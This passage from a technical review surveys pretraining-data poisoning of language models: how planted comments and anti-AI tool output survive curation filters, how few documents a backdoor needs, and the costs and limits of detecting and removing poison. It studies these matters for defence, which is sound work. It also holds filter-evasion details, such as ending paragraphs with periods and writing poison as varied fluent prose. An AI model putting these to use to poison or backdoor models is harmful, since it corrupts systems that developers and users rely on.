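5. Remove duplicates. Olmo 3's pipeline deletes exact copies, then near-copies such as the same article under a different header, then repeated passages of 500 bytes or more.
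6. Score the remaining documents with a quality classifier, and favor the ones with high scores.

Olmo 3's web data shrank as follows.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 billion |
| After rules and language identification | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
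| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The order varies between pipelines. *CuraWeb* (2026) removed exact copies before applying its blocklist, which cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

Olmo 3's pipeline discards about 96% of documents before the quality step. If it discarded them at random, an attacker could compensate by planting 26 times as much poison. Curation, like any other filter, therefore has to remove poisoned documents at a higher rate than clean ones.

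The way developers choose filtering rules gives little reason to expect the rules to remove poisoned documents. Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse sample of web text, and derived 16 candidate rules from values that were more common in the worse one. They trained small models with and without each rule and kept the three that raised benchmark scores most. One removes documents in which at most 12% of lines end with punctuation. A few hundred poisoned documents would barely affect an average benchmark score, so this procedure would not favor a rule that happened to remove them.

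Quality classifiers also learn from examples chosen for reasons other than detecting poison. For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, a large language model rated 460,000 pages for educational value, and Penedo and colleagues trained a smaller model to predict the ratings. Olmo 3's classifier learned to distinguish question-and-answer and chat data from ordinary web text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that such classifiers improve models largely by removing bad text, and that the text they keep doesn't necessarily resemble the high-quality examples. A poisoned document may therefore pass because it doesn't look like junk.

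### Following a planted comment through the pipeline

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who uses automated software to post comments on other people's websites. The attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will crawl and has no access to the training data. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a planted comment reaches the corpus:

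$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

1. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.
2. In stored copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. After text extraction, 71.9% of the planted comments remained.
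3. They ran the extracted pages through Olmo 3's filters. The rules kept 28.8% of the pages, language identification kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Together, the filters kept 5.5%. Removing duplicate documents made no further difference.

The result is $0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$, or about 0.13% of crawled pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, about the number that can backdoor a language model, would have to go through roughly 190,000 random pages. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would need to post on only about 6,300 of them.

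Graf and colleagues compare 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Olmo 3's documents, but the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, and Olmo 3's documents are a much smaller, filtered collection. Curation removes most clean pages too, so commenting on every available page would poison well over 0.13% of the final documents.

The 3.4% probably overstates how many pages an attacker can use. In a larger count of pages with comments, at most 23% let visitors post without an account. Some sites also block bots in ways that aren't visible in a stored page. Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, to avoid harming real sites. They also tested only one filtering pipeline, and others may keep more or fewer comments.

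Real comments on the same pages are the most useful comparison for judging the filters, and 7.2% of them survived. The filters had a true positive rate of 94.5% and a false positive rate of 92.8%, which means they removed clean comments almost as often as poison.

This happens because the filters score whole documents. A 37-word comment barely changes the length, symbol count or language score of a 1,000-word article, so the comment's survival depends mostly on the article. In an experiment that supports this explanation, Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. The content of the comments also mattered little. A page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia received a quality score about 300 times the threshold for its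 topic.

### Why advertisements don't get through

Anyone can buy advertising space on other people's websites, so Graf and colleagues also tested ads as a way to insert poisoned text. This failed before any quality filtering, because Common Crawl stores a page's HTML as the server sends it, before a browser runs the code that loads the ads. Among more than a million advertising slots in this data, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text ad.

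Loading 10,000 pages in a full browser filled most of the ad slots, but 75.9% of the ads were in frames from other websites, so their text is not part of the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but this was topic links generated by Google and stray program code, none of it written by an advertiser.

Advertising networks isolate ads for their own reasons, so this protection is accidental. It also doesn't cover sponsored articles and other ads that site owners place themselves, which the study excluded.

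### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the quality filters. They split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. The table shows how often the planted material remained after paraphrasing.

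| Planted material | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repetition of the question | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to a harmful request | 6.7% |
| The harmful answer to that request | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed unnatural-looking strings but kept most of the meaning. It could therefore disrupt the backdoors in these tests, which relied on nonsense words, but about two thirds of the false or biased claims remained. Similarly, in *Phantom Transfer*, paraphrasing the responses usually weakened the planted preference but did not reliably remove it.

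Graf and colleagues checked only whether the material survived in the text. They did not train models on the rewritten pages, so the table doesn't give attack success rates.

### Output from anti-AI tools already in use

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested material that opponents of AI already serve to web crawlers. One source was Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners configure their servers to forward crawlers' requests to the service, which returns a newly generated response each time.

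The researchers collected 2,000 responses and checked a sample of 322 by hand. They counted a response as defective if it called a nonexistent function, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic. By this standard, 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text was defective. One program had two branches reversed, so it discarded a value when it existed and tried to save it when it didn't.

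They then ran the code through a reproduction of the pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model. Among other things, this pipeline removes near-copies, automatically generated files and files with overly long lines. It kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the kept samples that were checked, 65.2% were defective, almost the same proportion as before filtering. But StarCoder2's training code comes from public repositories, so somebody would first have to upload the poisoned code to one.

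For text, the researchers reproduced the pipelines of the public corpora FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline. They also tested two *crawler tarpits*, Nepenthes and Iocaine, which waste a crawler's time by generating endless linked pages. Nepenthes uses a Markov chain, which chooses each word according to what followed the previous words in some source text. The resulting sentences make no sense, though their phrases sound normal. The table shows the share of documents each pipeline kept.

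| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

The unfiltered pages scored low partly because only 28.1% of them were in English. Of the pages that passed language identification, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2% and C4's kept 46.8%. FineWeb's pipeline therefore removed Poison Fountain text more often than it removed ordinary English pages, while C4's did not.

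FineWeb's apparent success came mainly from one rule, which requires most words to contain a letter and accounted for 97.2% of all removals. These removals had little to do with the errors in the poisoned text. Most Poison Fountain text is written as technical documentation, and the rule removed real documentation even more often. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also found that similar standard rules delete a lot of high-quality technical text. A developer who relaxed the rule to keep that text would probably let in more of the poison.

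### One period per paragraph

A blogger's homemade tarpit did much better than Nepenthes and Iocaine, with 69.1% of its archived pages passing FineWeb's pipeline. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt its page layout, filled it with their own Markov text and changed one feature at a time.

FineWeb's pipeline kept 91.9% of the pages of meaningless text when each paragraph ended with a period, and 16.4% of the same pages without the periods. The likely cause is FineWeb's rule about lines that end with punctuation.

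The other pipelines responded to different features. C4's pipeline kept 49.2% of the pages with periods and 7.4% of those without. It rejected about half of the pages with periods because the source text was Darwin's *The Descent of Man*, and C4's list of blocked words excluded pages that discussed sexual selection. DCLM-baseline's quality classifier rejected every page with periods, so a learned classifier can sometimes catch nonsense that simple rules miss.

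### Published attacks and pages found in the wild

Zhang and colleagues also tested three sets of poisoned examples from earlier research that were already known to affect models. One set contained backdoored film reviews, one targeted code completion, and one targeted the preference data used to make models refuse harmful requests. They ran each poisoned example and its clean original through the same filters.

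Survival rates for poisoned and clean examples never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned examples sometimes survived more often. For example, some replaced a short refusal with a long, fluent answer, which was more likely to meet the length rules. The rare-word trigger in the reviews had no effect on survival in any of the three text pipelines. It reduced survival by 3.4 points only after the addition of a perplexity filter, which removes text to which a language model assigns low probability. None of these datasets was designed as web pages for pretraining, so the test shows how the filters respond to the poison but not how such an attack would reach a crawl.

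Some output from these tools has reached real datasets. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three websites running them. Zhang and colleagues also searched 443 million FineWeb documents from two 2025 crawls and found one Nepenthes page. The page included the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language classifier had scored it 0.985 for English. Common Crawl had archived 36 Nepenthes pages in those two crawls. In the test, the reproduced FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, so about one of the 36 would be expected to pass.

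### Why fluent false text passes

Simple rules count features such as words, symbols and line endings, and a false statement can have the same counts as a true one. One Poison Fountain document gave advice for Python 3.20, a version that doesn't exist. Replacing the version number with a real one would not change the document's length, punctuation or language score.

Learned classifiers use more than these counts, but they still score a document by how much it resembles good text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave Poison Fountain text a higher average score than FineWeb's own documents, 1.21 against 1.14. DCLM-baseline's classifier passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain text, compared with 11.2% of English pages from the raw crawl. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports that just reformatting documents in the style of Wikipedia changed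 the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7% of them.

A perplexity filter would not help against this poison either. Poison Fountain text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so it was more predictable than real web text.

Removing duplicates works against attackers who post the same text many times. The blogger's tarpit reused its pages under different addresses, and its 179 archived captures contained only 55 distinct documents. But Poison Fountain generates new text for every request. None of the errors the researchers confirmed by hand appeared twice in the 2,000 responses, so searching for a known error would not find the others.

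Some newer pipelines consider accuracy. *CORTEX* (2026) includes factual accuracy in its quality ratings and lists such a rating as missing from C4 and DCLM. *Gaperon* (2025) trained a small classifier on 500,000 documents that a language model had labeled for factual reliability, credible sources and other criteria. Such a classifier may learn what reliable writing looks like, but it cannot check claims against outside sources.

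Larger models also had trouble finding the errors. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same definitions of a defect that the human reviewers used. Agreement among the humans was 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. Three models estimated the overall defect rate about right but flagged the wrong documents, which would make them poor filters.

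A developer can instead use information about where text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text during extraction and then deleting them or filtering them separately. This would stop a bad comment from passing the filters because the article above it is good, although deleting every comment would also lose honest discussion. They also suggest comparing crawls of the same page over time and treating newly added comments as riskier. Zhang and colleagues recommend blocking web addresses that people publicly identify as poisoning tools, which would have covered all three websites found in Common Crawl. These measures depend on knowing the text's source, while dedicated searches for poison examine the text itself.

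### What survival says about harm

Zhang and colleagues showed that defective code and meaningless text can pass curation. They did not train any models on the tools' output, so their results don't show how much of either would make a model worse.

Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, but they added the poison at fixed rates instead of using the poison that survived the pipeline. The poison favored one brand over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to statements favoring the attacker's brand. For the largest model, this rate rose from 52.5% without poison to 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, and to 71.5% at 0.1%.

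Most of the effect disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning on chat and safety data. The largest model then favored the attacker's brand 2.3 to 3.3 percentage points more often than a model trained without poison. The test compared probabilities, so it didn't measure how often a user would see a biased answer.

Even the lowest rate, 0.001%, would require a large campaign against a full-sized corpus. Olmo 3 trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens, so 59 million planted tokens would have to reach the corpus, or about 1.2 million comments at roughly 50 tokens each. At the survival rates HALFLIFE measured, the attacker would have to post about 30 million comments. A backdoor might need far fewer, but Graf and colleagues did not train a model on backdoor examples.

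## Searching a pretraining corpus for a few hundred poisoned documents

Ordinary curation removes poisoned web text at about the same rate as clean text, so a developer who wants to remove the poison has to search for it. An attacker may need to plant only a few hundred documents, and that number barely grows with the size of the corpus.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on about 10 or 40. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that the model would learn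 to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and totaled 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

Other backdoors followed the same pattern but required different numbers of poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch into German after a trigger, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Later training can also undo a backdoor. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the same kind of backdoor, fine-tuning on German questions with English answers brought the success rate close to zero. But that dataset targeted the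 planted behavior directly, and a real developer would have to know what the behavior was before building one like it.

The largest training set in these experiments had 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of what Olmo 3 trained on, so assuming that 250 documents would suffice in a corpus of many trillions is an extrapolation. Souly and colleagues also didn't test any filters. A perplexity filter would probably have caught much of their poison, because random gibberish is very unpredictable.

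### What 250 documents ask of a filter

In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 100 billion clean tokens. Even if it caught all 420,000 poisoned tokens, only about four in a million flagged tokens would be poisoned. (Banerjee and Aarne assume 1,150 tokens per poisoned document, or 287,500 in total, which gives about three in a million.) For half of the flagged tokens to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only one clean token in 240 million.

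Banerjee and Aarne warn that realistic filters would remove enough harmless data to make the model less capable. If a filter removes 0.1% of the harmless data, the effect depends on which data it removes. If the losses were spread evenly, the developer would train on 99.9 trillion tokens instead of 100 trillion, which should make almost no difference. But the same filter could instead remove everything on a subject that makes up 0.1% of the corpus. For example, a filter that looks for strange strings and commands would probably remove a lot of writing about computer security.

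People cannot review every flagged document at this precision. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the filter would flag 100 million of them at a 0.1% false positive rate, and reading each for one minute would take more than 800 working years. Deleting all the flagged documents without review remains an option.

The filter also has to catch enough of the poison. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a true positive rate of 99.9% would force the attacker to plant 1,000 times as much, which they note is still only 0.00029% of the corpus. But Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus, and the attacker would now need 250,000 documents instead of 250. This is a serious obstacle if every poisoned document is equally likely to be caught, although an attacker who finds a kind of document that always passes the filter would again need only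 250.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) argues that filters need near-perfect recall because so few poisoned documents are enough to install a backdoor. The required recall rises with the number of documents the attacker plants. If 100 remaining documents are harmless, as in the gibberish experiments, a filter facing $N$ poisoned documents needs a recall of at least $1 - 100/N$.

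| Poisoned documents planted | True positive rate needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% |

A mediocre filter could therefore stop an attacker who plants only the minimum number of poisoned documents. But the safe number may be well below 100 for other backdoors, and the defender doesn't know $N$.

### Topic filtering as evidence of what is affordable

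Developers can already score every token in a corpus by using a small classifier. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining data as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, while trying to preserve related knowledge such as biology. They judged that running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used the model's internal features to label a sample of 8.2 million tokens. They then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier to reproduce those labels and used it to score the whole corpus.

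One study compared two ways of removing medical content from training data. The first deleted whole documents, and the second filtered individual tokens by hiding them or leaving them out of the training loss. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, deleting documents made the model as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. Hiding individual tokens made it as weak as one trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences.

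These results show that filtering at this scale is computationally practical, but finding poison is a harder problem. Medicine is a large subject with plenty of labeled examples, yet the best token classifier still disagreed with the labels about 11% of the time. Errors at that rate would far outnumber 250 poisoned documents. Rathi and Radford also found that adding even a few random errors to the labels made filtering much less effective.

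Token filtering could still help by reducing how much clean text each false positive removes. A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, whereas a token filter could hide a planted comment and keep the article above it.

### Estimating the cost per document

Running a language model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. Estimating influence also requires computing a gradient, which brings the total to about six. The table assumes documents of 1,000 tokens and a chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. The results are rough estimates, and real costs could easily be several times higher.

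| Test | Parameters in the model | Cost per million documents | Cost for 100 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier, or text encoder for clustering | 224 million | $0.62 | $62,000 |
| Small language-model judge | 9 billion | $25 | $2.5 million |
| Large language-model judge | 500 billion | $1,400 | $140 million |
| Influence on a small stand-in model | 13 billion | $110 | $11 million |
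| Influence on the full model | 5 trillion | $42,000 | $4.2 billion |

The last figure is also the cost of the hypothetical training run on these assumptions, because both compute a gradient for every token. The stand-in model is far cheaper, but it would have to train on the entire corpus, at a cost of another $11 million. A sample of 260 billion tokens wouldn't work, because it would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 250 poisoned documents.

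A judge is more practical when the developer is training a larger model. Having a 9-billion-parameter model read the corpus would have taken Rathi and Radford about 1.7 times as much compute as training their largest model. For the 5-trillion-parameter model, it would add 0.06% to the training compute.

Clustering takes little compute, but it is unreliable when poison is rare. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested activation clustering on classes in which at least about a tenth of the examples were poisoned. For 250 poisoned documents to make up a tenth of a cluster, the cluster could hold only 2,500 documents, so the defender would have to divide the corpus into 40 million clusters. All the poisoned documents would also have to fall in the same cluster.

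### A staged search

A defender can save money by running the cheapest tests on every document and the expensive ones only on those that remain. The sizes and costs below are based on the same assumptions.

1. Search all 100 billion documents for known triggers and suspicious sources, which requires no model. Send any matches straight to step 4.
2. Score every document with a small classifier, and keep the most suspicious 0.1%. This costs about $62,000 and leaves 100 million documents.
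3. Group these by their features in a text encoder, and keep the 1% in the tightest groups, especially groups drawn from unrelated websites. Computing the features costs about $62 and leaves 1 million documents.
4. Have a large language model read the documents in each group together, since a pattern across several may be visible when each one looks normal. Keep the most suspicious 1%. This costs about $1,400 and leaves 10,000 documents.
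5. If the model has already produced a bad output, rank the remaining documents by their influence on it, for about $420.
6. Have people read the 10,000 documents. At two minutes each, this takes about 330 hours.

Step 2 uses nearly all the computation, and the total is tiny compared with training. A harder problem is that every stage can miss poisoned documents. If steps 2, 3 and 4 each keep 90% of the poisoned documents they receive, 73% reach the reviewers. With 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, the reviewers would see about 182, or one in every 55 documents they read, and 68 would escape. With 1,000, 271 would escape, which is enough to install the gibberish backdoor.

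The small classifier is probably the weakest stage, because it has to learn from examples of poison and the defender can only supply examples of known attacks. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting documents that the filters should catch, to check that nobody has tampered with them. A defender could also count how many of the planted documents each stage catches, to measure that stage's true positive rate for those kinds of poison.

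### Where to start looking

The classifier matters less if the defender has another clue to the poison. The simplest is a string that appears in many unrelated documents. Counting strings takes little compute and would find the trigger in Souly and colleagues' documents, which otherwise had little text in common. But a corpus of 100 trillion tokens contains a vast number of harmless strings that also appear a few hundred times, such as product codes and people's names. Removing duplicates would not help either, because the 500-byte passages that Olmo 3's pipeline looks for are much longer than a short trigger.

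Records of where and when each document was collected can narrow the search if the poison came from a few places. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing a stable web address and a timestamp for each pretraining document, and for synthetic text the name of the model that wrote it. They describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 later trained on. The text allowed users to bypass the model's safety guardrails. Once investigators find one such repository, they can easily use these records to find everything else from the same account. The records are less useful against comments posted on other people's websites, the method Graf and colleagues studied, because an attacker can spread the poison over many reputable pages.

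A developer can narrow the search by looking for documents that encourage a specific bad behavior. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to be easier than a general search, because there may be few catastrophic behaviors. For example, a developer worried about insecure code could look for the training documents that most encourage it, without having to recognize every kind of poison.

However, knowing the behavior doesn't reveal the trigger. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a research post, tried to work backward from the behavior to the trigger when the trigger is defined by meaning, such as a prompt that says the year is 2028. Its methods find a change to the model's internal features that produces the bad behavior, then compare that change with features whose meaning is known. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

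A model's output may also reveal the poison. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (Microsoft, 2026) shows that backdoored language models tend to repeat the text used to plant the backdoor. When the researchers prompted each model with only the special markers from its chat format, the output matched poisoned examples more closely than clean training data. It often included complete poisoned examples, with the trigger, the prompt and the planted response.

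Microsoft built a scanner that picks out suspicious fragments from this text and tests whether they act as triggers. Two signs of a trigger are that the model's attention stays on the fragment almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and that the output becomes much less random. The scanner works without prior knowledge of the planted behavior and without computing gradients. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. AI News reports that it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and found working triggers for most of the models trained to write vulnerable code.

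Someone who has a leaked fragment of an unknown trigger can search the corpus for it with very little compute. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too, so the search doesn't require the whole trigger. The scanner requires access to the model's weights, which a developer checking its own model has.

The main doubt is whether a model leaks pretraining poison in the same way. Microsoft planted its backdoors by fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up a much larger share of the data than in pretraining. A few hundred web pages among billions may leave a weaker trace, and chat-format markers may not prompt the model to repeat a web page.

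Leaks are also less useful when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short texts from a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one text was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The paper's detection score ranked this text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. The leaked question would have given a defender a hint about the topic but no string to search for.

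### Poison with no telltale string

Some attacks leave little for a string search to find. Hu and colleagues compared poison that imitates chat transcripts with poison written as ordinary prose. A filter can look for the transcripts' formatting, which is rare on normal web pages. The prose documents had no such formatting and varied in subject and style, and in some tests the trigger was an ordinary string that also occurs in harmless text. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters that look for known signatures or anomalies would have little to detect. The variety should also make the documents harder to group by their features. The prose poison was usually more effective than the transcripts, so the attacker didn't have to accept a weaker backdoor to avoid the filter.

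Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, went further and taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without putting either in the training data. They intended the method to help dataset owners detect unauthorized use. They used optimization to find text that would teach a model the response, and this text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. Even a defender who knew the secret prompt and response would find neither by searching the corpus. A classifier might detect the optimized text if it is unusual in some other way, but the defender would have to find it without knowing what it says.

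Influence scores suit this kind of poison better because they don't depend on shared words. But computing them with the full model takes too much compute for anything beyond a shortlist, and a shortlist made by string search would miss the poison. The defender would have to choose documents by source instead, or use a stand-in model and hope it had learned the same secret.

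## What to do after poisoned examples are found

A developer who confirms that some training examples are poisoned should keep a copy of them outside the training set to help find more poison and test the repaired model. There are four ways to repair the model.

| Response | Cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the examples and retrain | A full training run, or only the fine-tuning if the poison was there | Undetected poison plants the behavior again |
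| Return to an earlier checkpoint | All the training since that checkpoint | The checkpoint had already learned from some of the poison |
| Correct the examples and retrain | Retraining, plus writing the right responses | Nobody knows the right response, or undetected poison outweighs the corrections |
| Unlearn the examples | Usually much less than retraining | The behavior survives |

### Deleting and retraining

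Retraining works well for privacy requests, where the developer knows every record to remove. After an attack, the developer may have found only some of the poisoned examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that the remaining ones can plant the backdoor again during retraining.

Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* shows how much the remaining examples matter. They mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model trained on them give misaligned answers to other questions. Each method in the table removed 6,000 examples before retraining.

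| Method | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Similarity of changes in internal features | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Classifier on internal features | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |
| Perfect removal | 0 | 0% |

Influence functions removed more risky examples than the similarity method but left twice as many misaligned answers. The judge had an easy task because risky financial advice can be recognized by reading it.

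Deletion mostly failed on broader habits, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. Rosser and Lee removed the 10% or 25% of a fine-tuning set that seemed most responsible for each habit. This generally worked no better than random removal, except for refusals of harmful requests. They suspect the model had learned many of these habits in an earlier stage of training and that fine-tuning only brought them out. A developer should therefore check whether the model already misbehaved before fine-tuning.

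Deleting training examples can activate an attack. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who plants examples that together barely affect the model, then triggers a request to delete some of them.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A developer can save compute by going back to a checkpoint from before the model trained on any poison, deleting the known poison from the remaining data and continuing training. This requires a record of which examples the model trained on at each step. It works best when all the poison came late in training, for example in a batch of user feedback.

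Returning to a checkpoint from before the first poisoned document preserves almost none of the training when the poison is spread through the run. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average 1/251 of the way through training, or 0.4%. A checkpoint from 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100 of them. That was too few to plant the gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but it could be enough for another attack.

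### Correcting or rewriting the examples

Replacing a poisoned example's response with a correct one helps train the model to ignore the trigger. In Qi and colleagues' blended attack, correctly labeled images with the trigger weakened the backdoor, but the backdoor still worked more than half the time when these images outnumbered the mislabeled ones three to one. A developer would therefore need many more corrected examples than missed poisoned ones to stop an attack like this.

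In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting, upweighting and rewriting influential examples. They fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured how often each declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer.

1. Rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on this behavior, using EK-FAC.
2. Select 2.5% of the data from the top or bottom of the ranking.
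3. Delete these examples, double their weight, or rewrite their responses to encourage or discourage the behavior.
4. Retrain with the data in the same order, and compare the result with the same change to random examples.

Rewriting the identified examples consistently changed the behavior in the intended direction, and changed it more than rewriting random examples did. Deleting or upweighting them had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

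Luo and colleagues then repeated the comparison for refusals of harmful requests in a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows scores on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, and XSTest, which tests for excessive refusal. Higher scores are better on both. The influential examples are those predicted to support refusal most strongly.

| Change | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random | XSTest, influential | XSTest, random |
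|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.252 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.252 | 0.444 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.524 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.472 | 0.600 |

Deleting the influential examples reduced the HarmBench score slightly less than deleting random ones. Rewriting them had a much larger effect, but it also halved the XSTest score. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing harmless requests, although the score fell just as far when the new responses discouraged refusal. On another set of harmful requests, choosing influential examples made little difference. Rewriting random examples to discourage refusal lowered the score to 0.346, compared with 0.334 for influential ones.

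None of these experiments used planted poison. Many ordinary examples may support a habit such as refusal, so deleting 2.5% of the data can leave many of them in place. Deletion could work better against a few hundred poisoned examples whose trigger appears nowhere else in the data. Rewriting examples requires a clear right answer, and it can fail even when there is one. Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from their training data, and the retrained model used bold text as often as before.

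### Unlearning the examples

Unlearning methods change a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain examples. Interest in them grew with privacy laws that let people demand the erasure of their data, according to *Delta-Influence* (2024). One common method minimizes

$$\beta L_{keep}(\theta) - (1-\beta)L_{forget}(\theta)$$

Here $L_{keep}$ is the average loss on the data to keep, $L_{forget}$ is the average loss on the examples to forget, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. Training lowers $L_{keep}$ and raises $L_{forget}$, as in the last step of *Anti-Backdoor Learning*.

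Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested seven unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method the full list of poisoned examples, which a real developer would rarely have. They found that no method reversed every attack, even with a fairly large compute budget, and concluded that unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining.

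They also devised a test for traces that don't affect accuracy. The tester adds random noise $\xi$ to some training images and keeps a record of it. Training on these images leaves a faint correlation between the noise and $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image. After unlearning, the tester computes

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\varepsilon_p \lVert g\rVert_2}$$

for each image, where $\varepsilon_p$ is the noise's standard deviation. The average is close to zero if no trace remains. A developer can use this to check an unlearning method before relying on it.

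Later tests have not shown unlearning to be more dependable. *MUBox* (2025) found that its success against poison varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved an image classifier's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabeled images but not when unlearning 5,000.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies what developers can do after they detect manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster developed a method for developers who have found only part of the poison. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. *Hard to Forget* (2021) shows that an attacker can also use poisoned examples to slow down some unlearning algorithms, which reduces their main advantage over retraining.

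Pruning, which removes parts of the network, is no more reliable. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed half of the attention heads from backdoored language models. The success rate of attacks that suppress refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. For attacks that make responses negative, pruning 90% of the network raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

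### Using one confirmed example to find others

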